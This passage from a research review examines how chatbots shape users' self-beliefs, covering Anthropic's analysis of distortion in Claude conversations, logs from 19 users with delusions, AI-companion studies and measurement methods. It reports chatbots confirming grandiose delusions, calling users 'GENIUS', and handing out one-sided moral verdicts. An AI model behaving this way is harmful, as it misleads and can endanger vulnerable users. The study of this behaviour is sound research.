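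2. Claude Opus 4.5 followed written rules to rate each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of distortion.
3. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software sorted similar descriptions into groups, and a model summarised each group.

The summaries contain phrases that illustrate what people wrote but are not word-for-word quotations. The researchers defined the three kinds of distortion as follows:

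- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion.
- *Value-judgement distortion*: the user relies on Claude for moral judgements. In a moderate case, a user regularly makes requests like "tell me if I'm a good person".
- *Action distortion*: the user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to a partner.

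Opus rated the potential for distortion, whether or not the conversation actually had that effect on the user. The table shows how common each kind was. The severe rates for value judgements and actions are Anthropic's figures as The Decoder reports them. The last column is calculated from the number of conversations used for the group summaries, assuming these include every conversation rated moderate or severe.

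| Kind of distortion | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.48% (7,200 conversations) |
| Value judgement | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | 0.53% (7,883 conversations) |
| Action | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 0.88% (13,172 conversations) |

The true rates are probably a little higher, because in a test Haiku wrongly removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. Though such conversations are rare, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion if its rate matched Claude's.

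These rates don't show how many users were affected, because one person might have dozens of such conversations. The rates also vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

### Which of these categories concern the self?

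Sharma and colleagues did not design their categories to separate self-beliefs from world beliefs, and two of the three contain both.

| Kind of distortion | About the user | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Whether the user has ADHD, is burned out or is a prophet | What a love interest secretly feels, or whether the government is spying |
| Value judgement | Whether the user acted rightly, is selfish or is a good person | Whether a spouse is toxic or a colleague is a coward |
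| Action | Rarely, as when a user regretted sending a message Claude wrote because "it wasn't me" | What to send, sign, buy or say |

Opus had to rate "you're burned out" as a claim of fact and "you're selfish" as a moral judgement. The distinction is sensible, but the rules aren't always consistent with it. They exclude questions like "Am I smart?" from value judgements, yet one of their examples of mild value-judgement distortion is a user who asks whether he is a genius and gets a score of 94 out of 100.

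The rates in the first table are much too high to use as rates of influence on self-beliefs, because other people were the most common subject in both mixed categories. When Claude risked distorting users' view of reality, the subject was most often what someone else was thinking or feeling, although the user's identity and abilities also came up often. Value judgements were most often about people in the user's life, followed by whether the user had behaved rightly, and less often about the user's overall worth.

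A verdict on someone else can still change how users see themselves. If Claude tells a woman that her husband is abusive, she may stop blaming herself for their arguments. For someone like Leila, whose partner took her phone, that verdict could be accurate and valuable. Like Claude, Opus had only the user's account, so a high rating doesn't show that the verdict was wrong.

### Verdicts on users' own conduct

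In one group of conversations, users in family disputes asked "am I selfish" or "do I owe her", and Claude told them they "did the right thing" or "don't owe them anything". In another group, people having affairs asked whether they were justified, and Claude described the affair as "choosing authenticity". These replies resemble those in the randomized experiments on quarrels, which showed that such verdicts can make people more certain they were right.

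Another group of conversations covered habits such as spending, gaming, dating and drug use. In these, Claude went beyond flattery and told users what they should do. Users accepted its descriptions of their behaviour as pathological or virtuous, with replies like "you're right" and "I'll do it", and frequently adopted its moral language as their own standard. This is the closest the study comes to showing a change in self-belief. For example, a user might start by judging their behaviour ("I spent too much this month") and end by judging their character ("I have an unhealthy relationship with money").

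Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back. But agreeing in a chat is easy, and a user who writes "you're right" may not really agree. The severity of these conversations usually stayed about the same throughout. Sharma and colleagues think people were seeking repeated reassurance about one situation rather than forming an increasingly distorted view of it.

The rating rules also affect what the study can say about self-beliefs:

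- Opus did not count cases where Claude mainly agreed with a moral judgement the user had already made. If someone wrote "I was right to cut my sister off" and Claude agreed, that alone would not count, although agreement of this kind influenced people in the experiments.
- Brief reassurance in a crisis did not count either. In the researchers' example, someone who has just discovered a partner's affair asks "Am I stupid for not seeing this?" and "Do I deserve this?"
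- A user who kept asking for Claude's judgement on minor matters could get a mild rating even if Claude responded well.

The exclusions make sense for a study of whether people hand their moral judgement over to AI. But they remove many of the conversations in which a chatbot might confirm or ease someone's self-blame.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found such signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018 per cent, but none for value judgements. This is weak evidence that value judgements weren't distorted, because someone who has accepted a chatbot's verdict on their character usually has no reason to announce that their values have changed. The researchers also found no confirmed case on which to test this part of their classifier,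 so it might have missed some cases.

### The trend, and what users liked

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

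The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May. But it continued over several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a more sudden jump. More people were discussing sensitive subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the total. The data can't separate these explanations. The data also cover all three kinds of distortion, so they don't show that influence on self-beliefs in particular was growing.

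For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. The main exceptions were conversations in which people had acted on Claude's advice and often regretted it. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the result matches the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots.

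This would matter most if developers trained models to get a thumbs up. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations likely to lead Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that this model scored highest did little to increase or reduce such behaviour.

### From praise to a grand identity

The most extreme self-beliefs in the Claude data were grandiose. In several groups of conversations, users said they were prophets, divine beings or "Galactic Commanders", and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "you ARE". Users treated each reply as independent confirmation, but repeated agreement isn't evidence if the chatbot would agree with anyone.

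Other users believed they had made scientific breakthroughs, and Claude called their work "GENIUS" or "PhD-LEVEL". A reply like this can support both a belief about the world, such as "My theory of gravity is correct", and a belief about oneself, such as "I am comparable to Einstein". Physicists can check the theory, but a user who gives it up may keep some of the self-image.

Most conversations with potential for reality distortion escalated, unlike those involving moral verdicts. A user would make a claim, Claude would validate it, and the user would return with a bigger one. The formal model of a chatbot that validates ever more extreme hunches predicts this pattern.

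### Nineteen people with delusional experiences

Moore and colleagues looked at such conversations in much more detail. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they ran a survey in which people who felt chatbots had harmed them could upload their logs. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The final sample contained 391,562 messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

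These were severe cases. One person took their own life, and others suffered great harm to their careers and relationships. All 19 showed signs of delusion because the researchers left out logs that didn't. The study therefore shows how severe cases can unfold, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are in the wider population.

The team first read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score how well each code applied to each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or higher counted as a match. Three people checked 20 messages for each code, including ten that Gemini had marked as matches.

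The table shows the codes most relevant to how users saw themselves, with percentages averaged across the 19 people. The last column shows how many of the marked messages in the check were also marked by most of the human raters.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Human raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave grand significance to the user or the ideas in the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
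| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Said that other people admired the user, or would | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |

The code behind the 37.5 per cent figure covers messages that call the user's ideas special, as well as those that call the user special. One chatbot, for example, told someone that what they had described could become "multibillion-dollar IP". Gemini also seems to have applied the code too freely. If only 4 in 13 marked messages fit, the true share would be about 12 per cent. That estimate is very rough because it depends on 13 messages and the human raters often disagreed with each other. They were split, for example, over a reply that told an artist she was "a divine feminine soul".

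The researchers had no code for claims that the user had special abilities, but their summaries of the logs describe some. Four of the 19 people came to feel they had supernatural powers, and nine developed pseudoscientific theories. One asked the chatbot to list the powers in their body, and it went along with this. The same person believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Other common delusions were about the world, such as that the chatbot was conscious or that someone was watching, though some people also gave themselves a special role in them, such as prophet.

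Conversations tended to continue longer after messages that gave the user or their ideas grand significance. Such praise may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and get more praise. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it can't rule out that GPT-4o praised millions of people almost as lavishly without them becoming delusional.

### Who leads whom?

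Users bring self-images to a conversation as well as forming them there. A man who already believes he is a prophet may just be telling the chatbot what he has told other people. The 19 logs contain examples of influence in both directions. One person came to believe they had invented a way to see the future after the chatbot gave them a wrong explanation of physics. Another worked with the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its mystical persona, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

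*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to estimate how much the user and the chatbot influence each other. An experiment would give better evidence, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical. The researchers instead tested whether delusional messages from one side help predict later delusional messages from the other, beyond what the other side's own earlier messages predict.

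In their model, the probability $p$ that a user's next message is delusional depends on three things:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_H + \beta_{CH}\,z_{CH} + \beta_{HH}\,z_{HH}$$

Here $\alpha_H$ is the user's baseline, $z_{CH}$ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's delusional messages, and $z_{HH}$ is that of the user's own. Each $\beta$ sets the strength of one of these influences. Every new delusional message raises $z$, which then fades by a fixed proportion each turn. A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages.

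The table shows how the estimated influence of a single delusional message fades. A value of 0.69 means double the odds that a message is delusional, and 0 means no change.

| Influence | At the start | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
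| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a longer-lasting influence on users. That is correct, but both influences have almost gone after three turns, whereas each side's consistency with itself lasts. Averaged over all the messages, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. They raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 46 per cent.

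So the user may start the delusion, but the chatbot helps sustain it by sticking to what it has already said, and each repetition reinforces the user's belief. If the same applies to self-images, a chatbot that has once agreed that someone is a genius will tend to keep treating them as one, even when they change the subject or begin to have doubts.

The model predicted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user than when it didn't. This counts against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users, but it doesn't prove that chatbots changed anyone's beliefs. A shift in the topic or the user's mood could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages, but show up in the chatbot's first. Gemini's input for judging each message also included the three before it, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to mark the next one as delusional.

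The analysis also counts all delusions the same, including "The AI is alive" and "I am the prophet who woke it," although only the second is about the user. The researchers could code delusions about the user separately and refit the model to see whether the user or the chatbot tends to mention the user's special status first. If users usually do, the main danger would be that chatbots confirm grand self-images. If chatbots often do, they would also be supplying those self-images.

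## Whether the changes last: follow-ups, weeks of use and AI companions

Most experiments so far have measured how people saw themselves within minutes of a single conversation. Only a few studies have checked whether changes last or build up over time, and their results are mixed. In one, a small gain in self-concept clarity was still there two or three days later. In experiments that lasted between five days and three weeks, broad measures of self-evaluation changed little or not at all. Yet some long-term users of AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) describe large changes in how they see themselves.

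### A self-portrait, two or three days later

The best evidence of a change that outlasted the session comes from a study of AI-generated pictures rather than conversation. In *Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* (Guan, 2026), 80 Chinese-speaking adults each wrote 80 to 150 words about themselves, then spent a minute looking at an image ChatGPT made from their description. Another 84 people made an image of a fictional person or something else unrelated to themselves, 82 looked at a ready-made AI image, and another 82 described themselves but saw no picture.

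Participants used a seven-point scale to rate 12 statements about how clear and stable their self-concept was. They did this before the task, right after it, and 48 to 72 hours later. The table shows how much higher the self-portrait group scored than each of the other groups, after adjusting for initial differences in measures such as clarity and self-esteem.

| Comparison group | Straight after | 48 to 72 hours later |
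|---|---|---|
| Looked at a ready-made image | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Made an image of something else | +0.19 | +0.23 |
| Described themselves, no image | +0.15 | +0.16 |

The differences in the top two rows are small (0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations), but they did not fade. The bottom row is less certain, with a p-value of 0.047 straight after the task and 0.054 at the follow-up. Guan concludes that the picture added no reliable gain at follow-up beyond what people got from describing themselves. That is fair, but the estimate didn't shrink, so the result is not evidence that the effect wore off. The study was too small to measure the effect precisely.

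Participants could probably guess what the researcher hoped to find. They were asked whether they had a clear sense of who they were just after describing themselves and seeing their portrait, so they may have felt that the right answer was yes. A few days later, they may have remembered what they answered. The study also had no public preregistration. ChatGPT only illustrated what people had written about themselves, whereas a chatbot in conversation can introduce its own claims about them.

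### Five days of relationship advice

Personalised chatbots might influence self-beliefs more, because they can refer to information about the user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of the previous days' conversations. Another group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user's life and personality. The control group's chatbot began each session with no information about the user.

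By the fifth session, personalisation had not detectably changed people's general self-efficacy. Compared with the control group, the effect was −0.09 standard deviations with memory (p = 0.230) and 0.00 with the questionnaire profile (p = 0.985). The published standard errors put the true effect of memory between a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation and a very slight rise. A large benefit from personalisation is therefore unlikely, at least over five days.

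But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so a change in self-efficacy shared by all three groups would not show up in this comparison. Such a change is possible, because other attitudes shifted in every group. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session and thought it more competent, whether or not it knew anything about them. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also compared one chatbot with another, and found no reliable difference in self-ratings between users of sycophantic and neutral AI.

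Akbulut and colleagues may also have tested a milder chatbot than many people use. In a pilot, they noticed that the model made some conversations more emotional, so they instructed every version not to do this.

### A chatbot friend or a diary

*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did include a condition without AI. On each of five evenings, 52 students in Singapore talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as a friend for at least five minutes. On another five evenings, they wrote a diary instead. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to start with the diary, and left two days between the conditions.

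Self-esteem averaged 2.63 on a four-point scale after the week with ChatGPT and 2.72 after the week of writing. The difference is 0.29 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.045. This only just passes the usual threshold, and there are good reasons to doubt it:

- Self-esteem was one of ten exploratory measures of well-being, and the other nine showed no significant difference. With ten independent measures and no real effects, at least one would pass the threshold by chance about 40 per cent of the time.
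- The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It came to 1.06, so the results were almost exactly as likely with no difference as with one.
- Of the 86 students who signed up, 34 withdrew or failed to meet the study's requirements.

Even if the difference is real, the diary may have raised self-esteem, ChatGPT may have lowered it, or both, because Ho and colleagues did not measure self-esteem at the start. They write at one point that the chatbot "negatively affected" self-esteem, but their design can't establish that.

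### Three weeks with Replika

In a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. They measured self-esteem four times but left it out when they compared the two groups over time on loneliness, social health and similar outcomes. The data are public, so other researchers could compare self-esteem between the groups.

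Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. People who used it reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The researchers surveyed participants again four weeks after the trial but left out the questions on self-esteem.

### Trying out an identity on Character.AI

In these experiments, the researchers decided how long people used a chatbot and usually how it behaved, whereas Character.AI users decide both themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* is based on 22,374 posts from the service's Reddit forum, written between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers developed categories by reading a sample, then had GPT-4o-mini apply them to the rest. About 5 per cent of posts described playing a persona, such as a dragon, someone of a different gender, or the user with a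 few magical powers.

Some users were testing an idea they already had about themselves. One, who had been questioning their gender, tried using "he" and "him" with the characters. It felt amazing, and the user credits the service with helping them realise they were trans. Another, who had first presented as a girl, was happy to be the man they wanted to be with a chatbot that would never tell anyone.

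The characters often misidentified users. One user kept having to edit replies that called them "she". Another was repeatedly treated as an AI, so they added a line to their persona saying that they were a human being with blood and bones. Users can also delete a reply, or swipe for new ones until they get one they like.

Acceptance that users have arranged in this way doesn't show how other people would respond, but users can still learn from their own reactions. Someone who feels relieved when a character calls him "he" has learned something about himself, even if he had to edit the reply to make it say that. This is closer to Bem's self-perception theory than to Cooley's looking glass, because the evidence is the user's own feeling rather than the character's judgement.

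Corrections can also come too late. In a role-play about a cheating partner, a character told the user that they "just weren't enough". The user began to cry and blamed their own problems with self-esteem. They knew the scene was fiction, but the line matched something they already feared about themselves.

### People in relationships with AI

The longest periods of use were reported in interviews. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people whose romantic or other intimate relationships with AI had lasted from one month to nearly five years. Most were young women, and the researchers recruited mainly through the Chinese social network rednote.

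Several people said they had discovered or recovered something in themselves. One woman had modelled her AI partner on a violent ex-partner, then gradually reshaped it into a guide. She said she had become calmer when facing complaints at work and now felt "extremely confident", after a period when she had considered suicide. Another said her AI partner had taught her to love herself.

Others described using it too much, or becoming someone they liked less. Eight said they had become less motivated to spend time with friends and family. One woman said she had grown selfish and calculating, and became upset when anyone disagreed with her. She said her partner, friends and therapist had noticed a change for the worse. The therapist had first suggested chatting with AI, but later advised her to rely on it less. Another woman found herself constantly apologising to an AI partner that demanded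 commitments from her. A few people realised they were overusing it and tried to see others more.

Pang and colleagues explain these differences by proposing that AI amplifies whatever a person brings to it, so someone oriented toward growth will grow and someone inclined to avoid people will withdraw further. This is plausible, but the interviews can't test it, because the researchers learned both what people had been like beforehand and how things turned out from the same conversations. If AI amplifies a person's emotional state, for example, the woman who recovered from a violent relationship should have sunk deeper into despair. The researchers say instead that the AI reflected strengths she already had. Their explanation fits either outcome, so it can't predict which will happen unless someone measures those strengths before the relationship with the AI begins.

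### What self-selected accounts can show

These accounts come from people who chose to post or volunteered to talk. They can show that an experience occurs, how it unfolds and what the person believes caused it. They also suggest ideas that none of the experiments on self-ratings tested, such as that people might learn about themselves by trying out a different pronoun.

Users' own accounts can't show how common such experiences are or whether the chatbot caused them. Many people regain their confidence after a bad relationship without help from AI. People who now feel confident may also remember being less confident than they really were.

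The interview sample probably favours people who like their companions. Participants needed an ongoing relationship with an AI and at least ten posts or comments about it, so people who had grown bored or unhappy and left were not eligible. The interviewers belonged to the same community, which helped participants speak frankly but, as the researchers acknowledge, could have made the analysis too favourable.

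*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those, about a quarter, no longer used chatbots at all. The study measured well-being rather than self-beliefs, but its drop-out rate shows how hard it is to follow users long enough to see lasting change.

### Why the results are mixed

Chatbots may change how people see themselves only briefly, but the evidence for this is indirect. The stronger wish for company among Replika users disappeared even though they were still chatting every day. In the trial of a chatbot for people who had been through a breakup, the difference in distress between users and non-users more than halved between one week and one month. But neither a wish for company nor distress is a self-belief, and the gain from AI self-portraits lasted at least two days. Fading also can't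 explain why the five-day studies found so little, because they measured people at the end of the five days, before any effect had much time to fade.

The questions may have been too general to detect what changed. The trial of personalised advice covered topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. A participant could become more confident that she can say no to her mother without feeling more capable in general. In Jordan and colleagues' experiment, feedback about morality changed people's moral self-image but not their self-esteem, which fits this explanation.

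Research on loneliness offers a parallel. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but did not significantly predict change on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The single question may have picked up a real change that the broader measure missed. But answers to a single question are less reliable, and researchers who try several narrow questions are more likely to find a change on one of them by chance.

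Broad measures can miss change because people's scores on them tend to be stable. *The Developmental Trajectory and Influencing Factors of Self-Concept Clarity in Chinese Adolescents* cites an analysis of 70 results in which people's self-concept clarity scores correlated at 0.75 with their later scores, about as high as for personality traits. Still, the self-portrait experiment found a difference using a broad scale of this kind.

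It is also possible that a few users change a lot while most don't change at all. If one user in ten gained half a standard deviation in self-esteem and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, which even the trial with 992 people would probably have missed. If another one in ten lost the same amount, the average wouldn't change, and the spread of scores would widen by only about 2.5 per cent. To detect such changes, researchers would have to predict who is likely to change and recruit enough of those people.

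In the Replika trial, people who wanted company more at the start came to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52). But they did not score significantly higher or lower on a separate scale of social health, so they may have overestimated its effect on them.

The experiments seem most likely to have found no clear results because their measures were too general and comparison groups were missing. But these problems don't explain the interviews, in which people described changes large enough that a general scale should detect them. If those accounts are accurate, such changes must be uncommon or take much longer than three weeks. For most people, the effect on overall self-evaluation may be close to zero.

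### Adolescents

Lasting effects may be more likely in adolescence, when people are still working out who they are. Self-concept clarity is somewhat less stable at younger ages, according to the research on Chinese adolescents. It gradually rose in two groups of Dutch adolescents followed for six years, but a study that surveyed 2,001 Chinese adolescents three times found no change in average clarity.

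As of December 2026, no published study appears to track adolescents' AI use and self-concept over time. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) surveyed 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17, grouped them by their self-esteem at home, at school and among peers, and compared how the groups use AI. But it surveyed them only once, so it can't show whether self-esteem affects chatbot use or the other way round. In the year-long study of adults, feeling less socially connected predicted a later increase in chatbot use, so the influence may well run from how people feel to how much they use chatbots.

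*Significant Other AI* (2025) proposes diary studies of 8 to 12 weeks comparing a companion that responds to users' sense of identity with a chatbot that is only empathetic. The studies would measure users' self-concept clarity and self-esteem before and after. A study of adolescents would also need a group with no companion, because adolescents' self-concepts would be changing over those weeks anyway.

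## How changes in self-view are measured

Most studies of how chatbots affect self-beliefs depend on questionnaires. A questionnaire can miss a real change, or record a change when people have only begun to use the scale differently. Researchers also disagree on what to measure. The papers reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self* frame the self in six ways.

### The main instruments

| Instrument | Sample item | What it captures | Main weakness |
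|---|---|---|---|
| Trait ratings | Rate "cheerful" from 0 to 100 | Beliefs about particular traits | A good mood can improve almost every rating |
| Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale | "At times, I think I am no good at all" | Overall self-evaluation | Changes little in the short term |
| Self-Concept Clarity Scale | "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another" | How definite and consistent self-beliefs are | Doesn't show what the beliefs are or whether they are right |
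| General Self-Efficacy Scale | "I can usually handle whatever comes my way" | Confidence in coping with life in general | Misses confidence about one particular task |
| State Shame and Guilt Scale | "I feel remorse, regret" | Feelings at this moment | Doesn't ask who was to blame |
| Moral Self-Image Scale | How honest are you, compared with the honest person you want to be? | Current moral self-evaluation | The score also depends on the person's ideal |
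| Twenty Statements Test | "Who am I?", answered 20 times | Whatever people think of first | Hard to score |

Trait ratings are quick, and researchers can choose traits to match a chatbot's personality, as Li and colleagues did when they measured the distance between users and GPT-4o. But the ratings are noisy. In that experiment, people moved the sliders a lot in both directions.

The *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* (1965) consists of ten general statements, half of them negative. Rosenberg developed it with 5,024 high-school students in New York State. According to the University of Maryland, people's scores on two occasions typically correlate at 0.82 to 0.88, so one conversation is unlikely to change them much. Todd Heatherton and Janet Polivy's 1991 scale of state self-esteem is more sensitive to short-term changes. Jordan and colleagues report that scores on it fell after people heard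 they had failed an intellectual task.

Researchers also disagree about whether Rosenberg's scale measures one thing or two (self-confidence and self-deprecation). A chatbot that eases self-criticism without adding confidence might change only the answers to the negative statements, so studies should report scores for the positive and negative statements separately.

The psychologist Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published the Self-Concept Clarity Scale in 1996. Most of its twelve statements describe confusion, so people have to disagree with them to get a high score. For the self-portrait experiment, Guan used an adapted version in which agreeing lowers the score on only four of the twelve statements. Someone who strongly agreed with all twelve would average 5 out of 7, above the midpoint. So if seeing a portrait made people more inclined to agree with whatever they read, it would have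 raised their clarity scores even if they were no clearer about themselves.

The General Self-Efficacy Scale has no negative statements, so the same problem is worse there. *The General Self-Efficacy Scale (GSE)*, by its creators Schwarzer and Jerusalem (1995), recommends adding a few questions about the subject of the study. A trial of relationship advice could ask how confident people are that they can raise a complaint with their partner.

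The State Shame and Guilt Scale dates from 1994 and has 15 statements, five each for shame, guilt and pride. Cavalera, Pepe and colleagues (2017), in *A Short Version of the State Shame and Guilt Scale (SSGS-8)*, tested an eight-statement Italian version on 203 students and found a correlation of 0.67 between shame and guilt. People who feel one usually feel the other, so a study needs many participants to show that a chatbot reduced shame without changing guilt. The scale also can't replace a direct question about blame, because Daniel, who lied about the rent, and Leila, whose partner controls her phone, could both get the highest guilt score.

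A person's score on the Moral Self-Image Scale can rise because they think better of themselves or because they expect less of themselves. A chatbot that tells users not to be so hard on themselves might lower their expectations. Scores were also higher among people in a good mood (a correlation of about 0.32) and slightly higher among those who readily excuse wrongdoing (about 0.15).

All of these scales cover only things the researchers thought of beforehand. Kuhn and McPartland (1954), in *An Empirical Investigation of Self-Attitudes*, instead gave 288 students 20 blanks to fill in with statements about who they were. Their Twenty Statements Test could detect a change that no rating scale covers, such as a Character.AI user starting to describe himself as a man. But someone has to sort the answers into categories. Bettinghaus (1966), in *A Reliability Test of the Twenty Statements Test*,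 compared six coders on 150 sets of answers. Agreement was high on 72 per cent of the sets, short of her 75 per cent target, and was lower on longer sets. She suggested that respondents could code their own answers. The test also doesn't record how strongly people hold each belief, so "I am a mother" and "I am a bit untidy" count equally.

### Why before-and-after ratings can mislead

People often confide in a chatbot when they feel bad about themselves, and many would feel better a week later anyway. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. People with unusually low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, because part of the low score was temporary. If the average and spread of scores stay the same, the expected second score is

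$$m + r\,(x - m)$$

where $m$ is the average, $x$ is the person's first score and $r$ is the correlation between the two occasions. Suppose the average on Rosenberg's 30-point scale is 20, and a study recruits people who score 10. With a correlation of 0.82, their expected second score is 20 + 0.82 × (10 − 20) = 11.8. They gain 1.8 points without any help. A randomly assigned comparison group would gain the same amount, so researchers could subtract it. The interviews with people in relationships with AI had no such group.

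Remembering an earlier rating can hide a change in self-view. Someone who rated her patience at 60 ten minutes ago may choose 60 again to be consistent. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) describes an experiment on communication training with 37 hospital employees, in which rating oneself beforehand clearly affected later self-ratings.

First answers can also be unusual. Arslan, Reitz and colleagues, in *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity*, describe a tendency to report more negative thoughts and feelings on the first day of a study than on later days. This might help explain why the main change in the GPT-4o experiment was that people admitted to fewer faults the second time. The link is speculative, because those participants rated lasting traits and repeated the ratings within minutes. Arslan and colleagues recommend randomly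 assigning some people to skip some of the questions. If people who skipped the first questionnaire answer the second one differently from the others, the first one has influenced the results.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Researchers can mix the important questions with unrelated ones and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Giving the comparison group the same expectations helps more. If researchers introduce both groups' chatbots as good conversation partners, neither group has a reason to expect better results than the other.

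The hardest problem to solve is that people's standard of comparison can change. Suppose Tom rates his patience at 70, then spends a month with a chatbot that will answer the same question nine times without complaint. He now rates his patience at 55. He is no less patient with his children than before, but he is now comparing himself with the chatbot.

Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warns that a treatment can change the standard people use to rate themselves, which can invalidate even a properly randomised experiment. Standards can shift easily. Levari et al. (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots, and as blue dots became rarer, people began to count dots as blue that they had previously excluded.

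Howard's remedy is to ask people afterwards to rate how they were before. If Tom now says that his patience was also 55 a month ago, his standard has changed, but he doesn't think his patience has. However, these retrospective ratings depend on memory, and people who expect to have improved may remember themselves as worse than they were. Kelly points out that low retrospective ratings tempt people who run programmes because they make the programmes look more effective, but that such ratings aren't necessarily more accurate.

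Researchers can also ask Tom to rate a few invented people before and after the month. If his rating of a man who waits 20 minutes for a late friend also drops by 15 points, Tom's idea of patience has become more demanding. His lower opinion of himself could still matter, since he may now feel guilty about behaviour that never used to bother him. But it wouldn't show that he thinks he has started losing his temper more often.

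### What each comparison group rules out

| Comparison group | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | Time passing, repeated questions, regression to the mean | Whether any pleasant or thoughtful activity would do the same |
| A diary on the same topics | Thinking about one's life and putting it into words | Whether any conversation would do the same |
| A human partner, by text | The effects of conversation in general | Which difference between the person and the AI matters |
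| A chatbot with the opposite personality or stance | Anything the two chatbots share, such as novelty or attention | Which chatbot changed people, and which left them as they were |

The experiments on quarrels used only the last of these comparisons, which has the drawback shown in the table. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They also checked that each version behaved as intended by analysing its replies and asking participants for their impressions. Without such checks, a chatbot that ignored its instructions could be mistaken for one that had no influence.

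Conlon and Schwardmann efficiently included a no-chat condition by comparing people with themselves. Each person made ten decisions, some without AI, some after an ordinary chat and some after a more sycophantic one. This design works for separate decisions about money, but it would work badly for self-concept, because a person who feels more capable because of one conversation takes that feeling into the next.

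Few studies have compared chatbots with opposite personalities. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) randomly assigned people to discuss a topic for three to five minutes with either an extroverted or an introverted chatbot. The researchers measured participants' own extroversion and opinions beforehand, but repeated only the opinion questionnaire afterwards. Repeating both would have directly tested self-concept alignment and taken a few more minutes per person.

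Longer studies can vary the topic of conversation as well as the chatbot's behavior. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to daily conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Separately, it varied whether ChatGPT's voice was lively and emotional or "formal, composed, and efficient". Researchers can use a design like this to tell whether people change because they talk about themselves or because of how the chatbot behaves.

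### How many people a study needs

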